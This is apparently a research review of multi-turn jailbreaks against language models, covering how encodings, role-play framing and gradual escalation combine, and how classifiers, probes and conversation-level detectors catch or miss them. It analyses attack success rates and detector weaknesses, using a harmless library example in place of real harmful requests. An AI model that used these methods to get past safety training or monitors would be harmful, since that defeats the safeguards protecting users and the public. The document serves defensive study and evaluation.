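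The number of attempts can also reverse the sign of the apparent interaction. Suppose the four rates in the example were for a single try, and each condition then had ten independent tries on equally hard requests. The rates would rise to about 18%, 46%, 89% and 97%. Adding the separate gains to the baseline would predict an impossible 117%, so the pair would appear to fall 20 points short even though the techniques had not changed. Any report of synergy must therefore include the scale used and the number of attempts.

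## What happens when a disguise is used in a multi-turn conversation

In an escalating conversation, a disguise might get the model to answer a message it would otherwise refuse, or it might disrupt an attack that was working. The effect probably depends on the kind of disguise. A role or story can last for a whole conversation, while the model has to decode an encoding every time the attacker uses it. The evidence for this hypothesis is patchy, because the closest test of an encoding in conversation dates from 2024 and newer results for role-play don't isolate its effect.

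### Why framing may suit a conversation better than encoding

Suppose again that a model has learned not to reveal a library's opening hours. A visitor asks for a story about a librarian, then for a description of her walk to work, then for the scene in which she looks at the clock and unlocks the doors. Once the visitor has set up the fiction, each later message can be short and ordinary, because anyone writing a story would ask for the next scene. The model's scenes become part of the conversation history, so by the last turn it is mostly continuing its own fiction.

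The plot of the story also gives the visitor a reason for each step. Without the story, a stranger who asks when the staff arrive, and then how long they take to set up, has no obvious motive except to learn the opening time.

Suppose the visitor skips the story and writes every question in ROT13. If the model decodes each message correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it will decode all five messages correctly only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ = 0.59). Any misreading also stays in the history, where the model may build on it. The errors may not be independent, though. Each message the model decodes becomes a worked example for the next one, so the messages could get easier to read as the conversation goes on.

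Encoded messages are also conspicuous, which is the bigger problem for the attacker. Escalation depends on getting answers to harmless questions first, and *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* found that small models refused harmless requests more often when they were encoded. Qwen2.5 7B answered 89% of harmless requests in plain text and 70% of encoded ones. If its refusals are independent, encoding lowers its chance of answering three lead-in questions in a row from 70% to 34%. On the same assumption, Mistral 7B's chance falls from 97% to 5%. The harmless requests in that study shared their themes with harmful ones, so models might answer real lead-in questions more often, but encoding them would still cause some extra refusals.

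The attacker could avoid most of this drawback by encoding only the last message, but a successful escalation may leave nothing in that message to hide. In Russinovich and Salem's test with a swear word, the last message had to rely on the conversation for its meaning, and a more direct request nearly always failed. A message like "And what did she do next?" contains no alarming words for ROT13 to hide. Encoding is therefore partly redundant with escalation, which already makes those words unnecessary.

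Framing has weaknesses in a conversation too. A model can treat the role-play itself as a warning sign, as Claude v1.3 did when it refused a harmless request along with the harmful ones. Lampinen and colleagues found that a conversation changed a model's internal representation of truth much less when the text was explicitly science fiction. If the same is true of harm, a fictional setting could make the model less likely to lose track of what the user is asking for. Framing and escalation can also undo each other, as two disguises in a single message can, for example if the final request doesn't fit the story.

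If the hypothesis is right, escalation should work at least as well with a frame as without one, while encoding every turn should lower the share of messages that the model understands and answers.

### The same encoded requests in one message and in several

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, sent the same encoded requests both in a single message and split across a series of shorter ones. In both formats the model received the complete request only once, so the multi-turn format didn't give the attacker extra attempts. Few comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn attacks control for this as well.

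The encoding replaced whole words with other words. In the library example, a key might map "bakery" to "library" and "sings" to "opens", so that "The bakery sings at nine" means "The library opens at nine". Each word is spelled normally, but the model still has to decode the sentence. In the multi-turn format, the model received the key in pieces before the encoded request.

These conversations were longer, but they didn't build from mild requests to a serious one, and they didn't look ordinary. The study can therefore show whether splitting up an encoded request helps, but not whether encoding undermines an escalation that depends on seeming harmless.

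The researchers tested 382 requests on eight models, all now old. They labelled the answers by hand and left out the ambiguous ones. On average, the attack succeeded 21.0% of the time in one message and 24.1% in several. There is no clear average effect, because sampling error alone gives that 3-point difference a 95% margin of about 6 points either way, or somewhat less if results for the same request tend to agree.

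The average hides two changes that pull in opposite directions. Gibbs and colleagues also recorded how often each model understood the request:

| Model | Understood in one message | Understood in several | Change (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 67.4% | 47.8% | −19.6 |
| GPT-4 | 77.1% | 58.6% | −18.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 52.2% | 43.5% | −8.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.0% | 16.7% | −8.3 |
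| Llama 3 70B | 93.5% | 87.0% | −6.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.5% | 87.1% | −6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 52.2% | 56.5% | +4.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 72.2% | 83.3% | +11.1 |

Six of the eight models understood fewer requests when the request was split across several messages, and the average across models fell from 67% to 60%. This fits the idea that an encoding becomes harder to use when it is spread over a conversation. But among the requests that the models understood, the success rate rose from 28.7% to 36.1%. Multiplying these two rates gives about 19% for one message (0.67 × 0.287) and 22% for several (0.60 × 0.361), close to the measured overall success rates.

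The labels probably overstate how well the model understood, because the researchers counted every refusal as a sign of understanding. The later experiments with small models showed that a model can refuse encoded text without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Asking for an encoded reply

In some tests, Gibbs and colleagues also asked the model to reply in a simple letter cipher. This gives four conditions, since the prompt came in one message or several, with or without the instruction to encode the reply. All four used an encoded request, so none is a plain-text baseline.

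| Requests counted | Reply | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| All | Ordinary | 21.7% | 24.5% |
| All | Encoded | 20.2% | 23.7% |
| Understood only | Ordinary | 22.9% | 26.7% |
| Understood only | Encoded | 38.6% | 54.1% |

Among the requests that the models understood, the encoded reply and the longer format seem to reinforce each other. Separately, the encoded reply adds 15.7 points to the 22.9% in the first column, and the longer format adds 3.8. If these effects simply added together, the rate with both would be 42.4%. The measured rate was 54.1%, about 12 points higher.

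Across all requests, the interaction almost disappears. The same calculation predicts 23.0%, and the measured rate was 23.7%. The cipher cancelled the gain by making the task harder. Judging from the ratio between the two sets of rates, the models understood only about half of the requests.

The larger interaction is also less reliable than it looks. Each of the four "understood" groups contains different requests and a different mix of models. A model that can follow the hardest version is probably more capable than most, so the 54.1% may partly reflect those models' capability rather than the technique. Gibbs and colleagues worry that better models will understand more of these requests and so become easier to attack. That would follow if nothing else changed, but developers have changed how they train models to refuse since 2024.

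### Requests that worked in only one format

Some requests succeeded in just one of the two formats. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful requests worked only when spread over several messages, and 8.3% worked only as a single message. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a third worked only as a single message, and none worked only when spread over several. Gibbs and colleagues conclude that a defence against one format doesn't guarantee a defence against the other.

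The conclusion is sensible, but these mismatches are weak evidence for it. The researchers ran each request once per format, and random variation would produce many mismatches by itself. If every request had a 24% chance of success, two runs in the *same* format would disagree on 86% of the requests that succeeded at least once:

(2 × 0.24 × 0.76) / (1 − 0.76²) = 0.86.

The direction of the mismatches matters more than their number. The percentages for Opus are consistent with five requests mismatching in one direction and one in the other, out of 12 successes. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that random variation could affect the size of the differences but doubt that it explains all of them.

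They also tested the attacks against filters, and some got through. One filter built on GPT-4 blocked every multi-turn attack but also flagged 96.1% of completely harmless conversations in the same encoding. This is consistent with the encoding itself looking suspicious, and the number of messages probably made the problem worse, because one flagged message was enough to block a conversation. For example, a filter that wrongly flags a third of messages would flag 96% of eight-message conversations (1 − (2/3)⁸ = 0.96). The researchers' own filter, also built on GPT-4, blocked every multi-turn attack while flagging only 2.1% of the completely harmless conversations. Encoded conversations therefore don't necessarily look suspicious to a filter that can interpret them.

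Gibbs and colleagues didn't measure how much the encoding contributed. In early tests, attacks without an encoded request had an extremely low success rate, so the researchers didn't pursue them. Their study therefore lacks the plain conditions that the four-condition design requires.

### What human attackers chose

A person attacking a model by hand can write some messages plainly and save the encoding for the point in the conversation where it seems most useful. Some attackers evidently do this.

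In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses, to attack versions of Llama 3 8B with four different defences. The study came from Scale AI, which does red teaming commercially. The red teamers used 240 requests from HarmBench. Up to three people could work on each request, with up to 30 minutes per attempt.

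Human attackers succeeded on 70.4% of requests against one defence whose developers had reported a success rate of 0% for automated attacks. Against the other three defences, their success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Of the successful HarmBench attacks, 91.62% took more than one turn.

The researchers collected 537 successful conversations from this and a related experiment, averaging about five messages each. The red teamers labelled each conversation with its main tactic. Obfuscation, which includes some encodings, worked against every defence, as did asking directly and a tactic that depends entirely on leading the model towards the goal over several turns. One published example puts a request written in look-alike characters into a multi-turn conversation.

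An encoding doesn't always ruin a conversation, but the data can't show how often it helps because the collection contains only successes. A tactic that failed 19 times out of 20 could still appear in it against every defence, given enough attempts. Each conversation also has only one label, which hides mixed tactics. If a red teamer escalated for four turns and encoded the fifth message, the conversation would be labelled either escalation or obfuscation, depending on which the red teamer thought mattered more.

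*Guarding the Guardrails* avoids both problems because its red-teaming challenge kept failed attempts and allowed several labels per conversation. Forty-eight master's students each had a two-hour session with Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. They produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 (13.6%) succeeded.

| Techniques in the conversation | Conversations | Success rate |
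|---|---:|---:|
| Family that includes gradual escalation | 198 | 17.2% |
| Roles and fiction | 696 | 15.1% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 6.4% |

The hypothesis predicts this order, but the margins are small. The gap between roles and encodings is 5.7 points, with a 95% range of about 5.5 points either way. Encodings did only 3 points better than no technique, which could easily be chance. The groups also overlap, because a conversation with both a role and an encoding counts in both rows.

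The 9.4% success rate for encodings may mostly reflect trigger phrases. The family also covers paraphrases, less common languages and short trigger phrases, none of which a model has to decode. Trigger phrases used alone succeeded in 12 of 41 conversations. If those conversations belong to this family, as the taxonomy suggests, everything else in it succeeded in only 1 of 98. But the results also list a separate category for automatically discovered triggers, which also has 12 successes. The same conversations may have been counted there instead, in which case the 9.4% doesn't include them.

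The escalation results show no sign that adding other techniques helped. Gradual escalation alone succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations (33%). Attacks succeeded in 22 (14%) of the other 162 conversations in its family, which include combinations as well as two other techniques. This comparison is only weak evidence, because the students may have saved combinations for the harder of their nine tasks, which ranged from eliciting harmful information to getting the model to reveal a hidden word.

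### Counting techniques in a dataset of successful attacks

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger collection, with 10,389 scripted attack conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful aims. It classifies 5,796 of the conversations as multi-turn escalation, 3,707 as role and scene manipulation, and only 34, about 0.3% of the total, as obfuscation or encoding.

But these figures show how common each technique is in the collection, and Song and colleagues chose conversations for it largely because they had worked on test models. If T means that an attack used a given technique and S means that it succeeded, then

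P(S | T) = P(T | S) × P(S) / P(T).

A collection of successful attacks gives an estimate of P(T | S), the share of successes that used the technique. To find P(S | T), the technique's success rate, one also needs to know how often attackers tried it. Suppose attackers try role-play 1,000 times and succeed 100 times, and try an encoding 20 times and succeed 10 times. Role-play is then ten times as common among the successes, although its success rate is 10% and the encoding's is 50%.

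Song and colleagues probably also made encodings less common in the collection by the way they built it. They started from existing datasets, trained language models to write new attacks, and then retrained the models on the attacks that succeeded, so a technique that was rare at the start would tend to stay rare. They tested the attacks on open models, which may be worse at decoding than the largest commercial ones.

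Song and colleagues also discarded any conversation that had drifted too far from its original aim. To measure drift, they compared the embedding of the conversation, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with the embedding of the plain request. This is reasonable, but a small embedding model may give a low similarity score to "The library opens at nine" and its encoded version, "Gur yvoenel bcraf ng avar", so the check could have removed encoded attacks that worked. They didn't report how many encoded attempts they discarded at each stage, so the figure of 34 could reflect failed attacks, the similarity check or a lack of attempts.

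The counts also don't measure combinations. They add up to 10,393, almost exactly the number of conversations, so nearly every conversation must have a single label. A story that escalates over five turns is counted under either role-play or escalation, although it uses both. The 3,707 role-play conversations are good evidence that a frame can survive several turns, which is part of the hypothesis, but they don't show that the frame made the attack more successful.

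### Commercial models in 2026

In *Proprietary Problems* (May 2026), Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models, which developers offer as a service without releasing the models themselves. Both work for Cisco, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection. The models they tested are much newer than those in the 2024 experiments, though some already have successors.

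Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The researchers tested the models without the content filters or instructions that a finished product might add. Single-turn success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. The table gives results for nine of the models.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change (points) |
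|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
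| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

Cisco's earlier study of open-weight models, which anyone can download, also found them between two and ten times as vulnerable to multi-turn attacks as to single-turn ones, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DIGIT reports that the highest multi-turn success rate was 92.78%, against Mistral Large-2.

It's hard to tell how much of the increase comes from escalation itself, because a multi-turn attacker also gets more chances. For GPT-5.4, about ten independent tries with a 2.74% chance of success each would be enough to reach 24.68%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok without reasoning would need about five tries, and Gemini 3 Pro between six and seven. These figures are rough, but they show that a modest number of tries alone could produce increases of this size.

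Extra attempts can't explain the Amazon models' lower success rates in multi-turn attacks, because more chances should never lower an attacker's success rate. The two tests must differ in some other way. Conley and Chang compared single-turn and multi-turn rates for each model, but the two sets of attacks are different sizes, and their requests can't be matched one to one. Many of the single-turn prompts also already used impersonation, paraphrase or another disguise, and the team had deliberately included prompts with high success rates. The Nova models may be weak against those particular prompts. The figures support Conley and Chang's advice to test both kinds of attack, but they don't measure how conversation changes the success rate of a fixed request.

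The multi-turn rates are also less precise than one would expect from the number of attacks. The attacks came from 1,456 conversations, about 97 per model, and attacks within the same conversation may succeed or fail together. For a model with a rate near 25%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 4 percentage points either way if all 466 attacks are independent, and nearly 9 if only the conversations are independent. The largest differences between models would still be clear with the wider interval, but the order of the models with rates between 11% and 17% would be uncertain.

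### Role-play and reasoning in the Cisco tests

Conley and Chang divided the multi-turn attacks into five families of strategy. Across all the models, role-play had the highest success rate, 29.89%, and Crescendo had the lowest, 20.04%. This is the best recent evidence that framing works well in conversation.

This result isn't evidence that framing improves escalation, because the study treated the two as alternative strategies. Testing the combination would require comparing escalating conversations with and without a role. Role-play may also rank first because it is a strong disguise in general, since a form of impersonation had the highest success rate of any single-turn procedure, 37.50%.

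The averages also depend heavily on a few models. Assuming every model faced the same number of attacks, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok without reasoning account for about 39% of multi-turn successes. The median model's attack success rate was 16.20%, well below the average of about 28%. Within each strategy family, the most and least vulnerable models differed by 79.51 to 89.25 percentage points, far more than the 10-point gap between role-play and Crescendo. A developer would learn more from the results for their own model than from the overall ranking of strategies.

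The study has no separate multi-turn figure for encodings. Its single-turn prompts included obfuscation, but the two most successful types of single-turn technique were direct manipulation of the model's instructions (23.68%) and a token-based technique (22.58%).

Reasoning made Grok 4.1 Fast safer in Cisco's own results, although press accounts have disagreed about this. With reasoning on, the multi-turn success rate fell by about half, from 88.30% to 43.47%, while the single-turn rate fell by less than a third, from 34.15% to 23.98%. One possible reason for the larger multi-turn drop is that a model that reasons before it answers can look back over the conversation and work out where it is heading. Conley and Chang didn't test this explanation, and the comparison covers only one model. Even with reasoning on, the model remained far more vulnerable than most of the others.

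### Testing an encoding during escalation

None of these studies tests encoding and escalation both separately and together on 2026 models, with the same number of attempts allowed for each condition. FAR.AI's tests come closest in some respects, since they used newer models and allowed both encodings and fixed follow-up messages. But their results don't separate the effects of the two, and fixed follow-ups can't adapt to the model's replies as an escalating attacker would.

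A direct test could start from the four conditions described earlier and vary when the encoding or role appears. One version would encode every message and another only the last. Two more would introduce a role either at the start or only at the end. If framing helps because it persists, the early role should work better than the late one. If encoding hurts because it makes each message conspicuous, encoding the whole conversation should work worse than encoding only the last message.

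Researchers should also record the turn at which each attack fails and why. One attack may fail at the second message because the model refuses a harmless question, while another may reach the last message but fail because the model misreads the request. If neither happens and the encoded version succeeds about as often as plain escalation, the encoding was probably redundant. Running the same conversations with harmless final requests, as in the tests of encoded text, would help distinguish these cases.

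## Defences that decode messages and judge whole conversations

A defence against combined attacks has to work out what a disguised message means and detect escalation across a conversation. How well it can do either depends on whether it examines one message, the model's answer, the whole conversation or several conversations.

### Decoding messages before checking them

The simplest defence against encoding is to turn a message back into plain text before a classifier reads it. For "Gur yvoenel bcraf ng avar", the steps might be:

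1. Replace look-alike characters and odd spacing with standard ones. This message has none, so it stays as it is.
2. Try each known decoder. Reading the text backwards gives "rava gn farcb leneovy ruG", and ROT13 gives "The library opens at nine".
3. Keep the results that look like ordinary language, which here leaves only the ROT13 version.
4. Run the classifier on both the original and the decoded text, and act if either is harmful.

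The classifier needs the original message as well as the decoded one because decoding can garble ordinary text. A leetspeak decoder that changes 1 to "i" and 0 to "o" would turn "Room 101" into "Room ioi".

Known encodings are easy to decode because developers can write the decoders in advance. A cipher that shifts every letter by the same amount has only 25 possible shifts, so a filter can try them all. Stacked encodings take more work because the filter has to try sequences of decoders. With 20 decoders and up to three layers, there are 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 sequences. A computer can try that many, but each extra sequence is another chance to mistake nonsense for a real message.

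No ready-made decoder exists for an invented encoding. In the kind of word substitution that Gibbs and colleagues tested, "The bakery sings at nine" could mean "The library opens at nine". The coded sentence is good English, so the third step gives no reason to look further. The key may also be in an earlier message, so a filter that reads one message at a time won't have it when checking the coded sentence.

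An attacker who invents an encoding has to explain it to the target model, so a defence that reads the whole conversation has the explanation too. A classifier as capable as the model should usually be able to decode whatever the model can. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that defences should be this capable. The filter that Gibbs and colleagues built on GPT-4 suggests that this can work, since it blocked every encoded multi-turn attack with few false alarms.

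Decoding does nothing about framing, because a request framed as a story is already readable. Cleaning up single messages seems to do little about escalation. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of processing the input against five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 58.3% of requests on average. Paraphrasing each message lowered this to 54.6%. SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to copies of a message and combines the results, lowered it to 55.2%.

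The third method, backtranslation, did better, at 44.6%. It infers from the model's answer what the request was, then checks whether the model would refuse that request. This check depends more on the model's answer than on the wording of the original message.

### Training the model to work out what a request amounts to

A model can make a similar check itself if its developers train it to reason before answering, using examples that include the reasoning behind each refusal. For a model that must not reveal a library's opening hours, that reasoning might be "decoded, this message is a request for the library's opening time", "this scene would have to include the opening time" or "combined with my last two answers, this answer would reveal the opening time".

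In all three cases, the model's reasoning is about what the user would know after reading the answer. The same reasoning applies to encodings, stories and conversations, so this training could in principle counter both disguise and escalation. It still depends on the model correctly decoding the message and judging the harm, and some persuasive framings seem to change that judgement.

The evidence discussed so far is only suggestive. In Cisco's tests, turning on reasoning halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast, but the comparison didn't isolate the effect of safety training. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, neither fine-tuning on reasoning nor the two methods the researchers compared it with met all three of their goals for refusal.

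Developers can also train a model on combined attacks, but they can't cover every combination. The 67 techniques in FAR.AI's tests form 2,211 pairs, and adding a third technique or another turn creates many more combinations. Developers could train on some pairs and test on others to see whether the model has learned to find the request behind a disguise or has only memorised particular disguises.

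Each harmful training example also needs a harmless counterpart in the same format. Otherwise a model could learn to refuse anything encoded, as Llama 3.1 8B seemed to do when it refused 99% of both harmful and harmless requests. For a combined attack, the counterpart might be a conversation in which a user sets a puzzle in ROT13 and solves it with the model over several turns.

### Reading the request and the answer together

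A separate classifier adds a check that doesn't rely on the model's own judgement. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers system used two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", written rules about which content to allow and which to block.

According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of testing for universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that work across many questions. But it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. An updated version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that this version required 23.7% extra computing power and that a public contest to break the system produced one universal jailbreak.

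Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers later found other ways past this design. Two of these lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The new version replaces the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. The answer "At nine" means little by itself, but after "When does the library open?" it reveals the opening time. The exchange classifier checks the request first and then the answer in small batches as the model writes it, so it can stop an answer partway through.

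The Anthropic team compared four systems by having testers try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as "high-risk" if it drew answers to more than five of the questions and each of those answers scored at least half as high for relevant detail as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Test queries | Found per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Real queries refused |
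|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The discovery rate fell, but the counts are small. If the exchange classifier were no better than the separate classifiers and discoveries were independent, it would still have two or fewer of the 15 discoveries about 25% of the time by chance. The same calculation gives about 15% for the production system. The later rounds also used different questions and rewards, and the systems protected different Claude models.

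The results for universal jailbreaks show a similar pattern. Testers found four attacks that got the model to answer all eight questions despite the separate classifiers, taking 27 hours on average. They found one that worked against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none that worked against the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours. They also found none against the two-stage system, but experts outside the testing programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort, so the production system may also have undiscovered weaknesses.

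### How the newer classifiers became cheaper

The two-stage system saves money by running a small classifier on all traffic and a larger one only on the roughly 10% that the small one flags. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because a flag only leads to a second check.

The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. The probe reads hidden states that the model has already computed, so it costs almost nothing to run. In December 2025, it sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage, which combined the two scores:

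z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

A higher score means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the larger classifier made different mistakes more often than two separate classifiers did, which helps explain why combining them worked well.

Training the probe was hard because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe must score every token. Two stories might share the same opening in a library, but one ends harmlessly and the other gives away the hours. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

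The researchers dealt with this in two ways. They averaged the probe's score z over the last M = 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not set off an alarm:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16.

If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −1, the average is (8 − 15)/16 = −0.44, which still counts as harmless. They then weighted the training error at each token by

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ),

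where the sum covers all the scored tokens and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens that the probe already considers harmless get very little weight, so it can score the shared opening as harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm gets a lot of weight. This suits escalation, where the early turns really are harmless.

The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the two figures come from different measurements. In the paper's own comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of real queries, so the new design accounts for much less of the improvement than the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% implies. The exchange classifier and the two-stage system both refused fewer queries than the final version. All four systems cover only weapons of these kinds, so the results don't show how they would handle other harms, such as fraud or cyberattacks.

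### How much of the interaction a defence reads

How much of a conversation a classifier reads limits what it can detect, however good it is. A defence that reads only one turn can't tell from "Do they unlock the doors straight afterwards?" that a visitor is working out the opening time, because harmless users ask the same question. A defence that reads the whole session can also use the earlier answers about the staff.

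Judging a whole session may not be enough if the visitor splits the questions between two conversations, because the defence then has to link them. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish three scopes of observation: one turn, one session and linked sessions. They say attacks that explore several versions of a conversation also need linked observation, because the pattern appears only when someone compares the versions.

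To link sessions, a provider has to store conversations and connect them to a user, which reduces users' privacy. The provider also can't follow an attacker who moves to another provider. Li and colleagues argue for linked observation based on how the attacks work, but they did not test a defence that uses it.

Reading a whole session doesn't mean waiting for it to end. A detector can update its estimate after each turn. If p_t is the estimated probability that a conversation is a jailbreak given everything up to turn t, the alarm goes off at the first turn where p_t reaches a threshold τ:

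t_alarm = min { t : p_t ≥ τ }.

Li and colleagues recommend evaluating whether such a detector is eventually right, how early it raises the alarm, and how stable its decisions are. An alarm raised after the harmful answer may help an investigation but comes too late to stop that answer.

### A detector trained on whole conversations

Hu, Salih and colleagues at the security company Zscaler described a detector built to monitor whole conversations in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (June 2026). They trained it on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks. Of the 48,339 jailbreaks, 24,392 used a persona, a fictional scenario or another framing over several turns, so the training data included combined attacks.

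The detector first uses a small language model to summarise each turn separately as a list of numbers. A second network then reads the summaries in order and can look back at individual words in any turn. This design saves computing power. Comparing every token with every other token in 24 turns of 256 tokens takes 6,144² ≈ 37.7 million comparisons per layer. Comparing tokens only within each turn takes 24 × 256² ≈ 1.6 million, and the second network adds only a little.

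Hu and colleagues tested the detector on 14,038 other conversations. Recall is the share of attacks that a detector catches.

| Detector | Recall | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, majority of three checks | 37.0% | 3.2% |
| Turn summaries averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
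| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |

The two Llama results show that access to the whole conversation isn't enough. Llama caught hardly any more attacks when it read the whole conversation than when it read four turns, although the instructions also differed between the two tests. A classifier that was trained on the same data and only averaged the turn summaries worked about twice as well. Training on multi-turn attacks probably made a large difference, and comparing the turns with each other added another 16.5 points.

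The comparison with Claude Opus 4.7 may favour the detector, because Hu and colleagues trained it on the same broad kinds of attack that appear in the test and took harmless conversations for the training and test sets from several of the same collections. They removed duplicates, but the detector could still have learned the style of these sources. Language models also generated more than half of the test attacks. The detector could perform worse on attacks from other sources.

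The detector is also limited to 256 tokens of each turn and the 24 most recent turns, while the longest test conversation had 102 turns. Hu and colleagues leave tests against attackers who adapt to the detector to future work.

### When more context hides an attack

Another 2026 study tested a detector designed for single messages. GradSafe reads the protected model's gradient, which shows how the model's parameters would have to change to make a given output more likely. It adds "Sure" after the user's message, calculates the gradient for that reply and measures how closely it points in the direction found for known unsafe prompts:

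S(x) = cos(gradient for x followed by "Sure", unsafe direction).

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, applied this score to a sliding window of one or more user messages and kept the highest result in each conversation. They used the 537 successful conversations that Scale AI's red teamers wrote. They measured AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

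With a window of three messages, the AUC was 0.98 against 183 harmless conversations written by a language model, but 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. The alarm threshold transferred even worse. A setting that flagged 8.7% of the artificial conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. A few of the real conversations contained jailbreak attempts, but that can't explain most of the difference.

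Longer windows made detection worse, lowering the AUC from 0.81 for single messages to 0.76 for three messages and 0.74 for the whole conversation. Sheta and colleagues think that harmless messages dilute the signal from the few revealing ones. The best setting caught only 51% of attacks when it flagged 10% of harmless conversations.

GradSafe and the Zscaler detector use context differently, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the Zscaler study, where comparing turns helped a lot. GradSafe joins several messages and compares the result with a direction learned from single prompts, while the Zscaler detector learned from conversations how turns relate. Likewise, a probe trained on single exchanges classified successful escalation as benign, while a direction learned from changes between turns detected growing risk.

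GradSafe did no better than guessing on 149 successful conversations from automated Crescendo attacks, with an AUC of 0.50 when it scored single messages. Its AUC fell to 0.31 with three-message windows, which means it usually rated the attacks as less suspicious than ordinary conversations. This is partly because this version reads only the user's messages, while the harmful content in a Crescendo attack usually appears in the model's answers, which an exchange classifier also reads.

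The result also depended on the protected model. On Qwen2.5 7B, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.59, and reading the whole conversation worked best, the reverse of the pattern on Llama 3.1 8B. A developer would therefore have to use real conversations to choose the window and threshold for each model.

### Disrupting the attacker's feedback

Automated attackers often use a judge of their own, which scores each answer to guide the next message. Gong and colleagues propose D-Judge, a defence designed to make those scores misleading. It rewrites every answer before the user receives it, keeping the meaning but changing the wording so that a judge will score it as more harmful. The attacker may then build on messages that didn't work, or stop because the judge has wrongly scored the attack as successful.

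The rewriter is a language model with 4 billion parameters. Gong and colleagues trained it on pairs of answers with the same meaning but different harmfulness scores from a safety classifier. A second model checks that the original and rewritten answers imply each other. If they don't, D-Judge tries again, up to five times.

D-Judge lowered the average success rate of the five attacks on GPT-4o from 58.3% to 8.6%. The best conventional defence, a classifier that reads queries and responses without the conversation history, lowered it only to 40.4%. Two detectors that use the conversation history did worse, at 50.2% and 54.2%, so access to more of the conversation again did not guarantee better protection.

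The test favours D-Judge because the researchers ran all five attacks in a form that relies on a judge's scores. Some of the protection also came from attacks stopping too early. Against X-Teaming, the strongest attack under this defence, success fell from 73.0% to 17.0%, but only to 30.8% when the attacker kept going after the judge scored a response as successful. The size of the drop also depended on the attacker's judge. In a separate test, success fell from 51.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o, but from 65.2% to 34.8% with the newer GPT-5.4.

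If the model produces a harmful answer, D-Judge rewrites it but keeps its meaning, so the harmful content still reaches the attacker. Gong and colleagues say that D-Judge is unlikely to work against attacks prepared on another model, and a person who reads the answers without a judge is unlikely to be misled. It is therefore more useful for slowing down automated searches than as the only safeguard.

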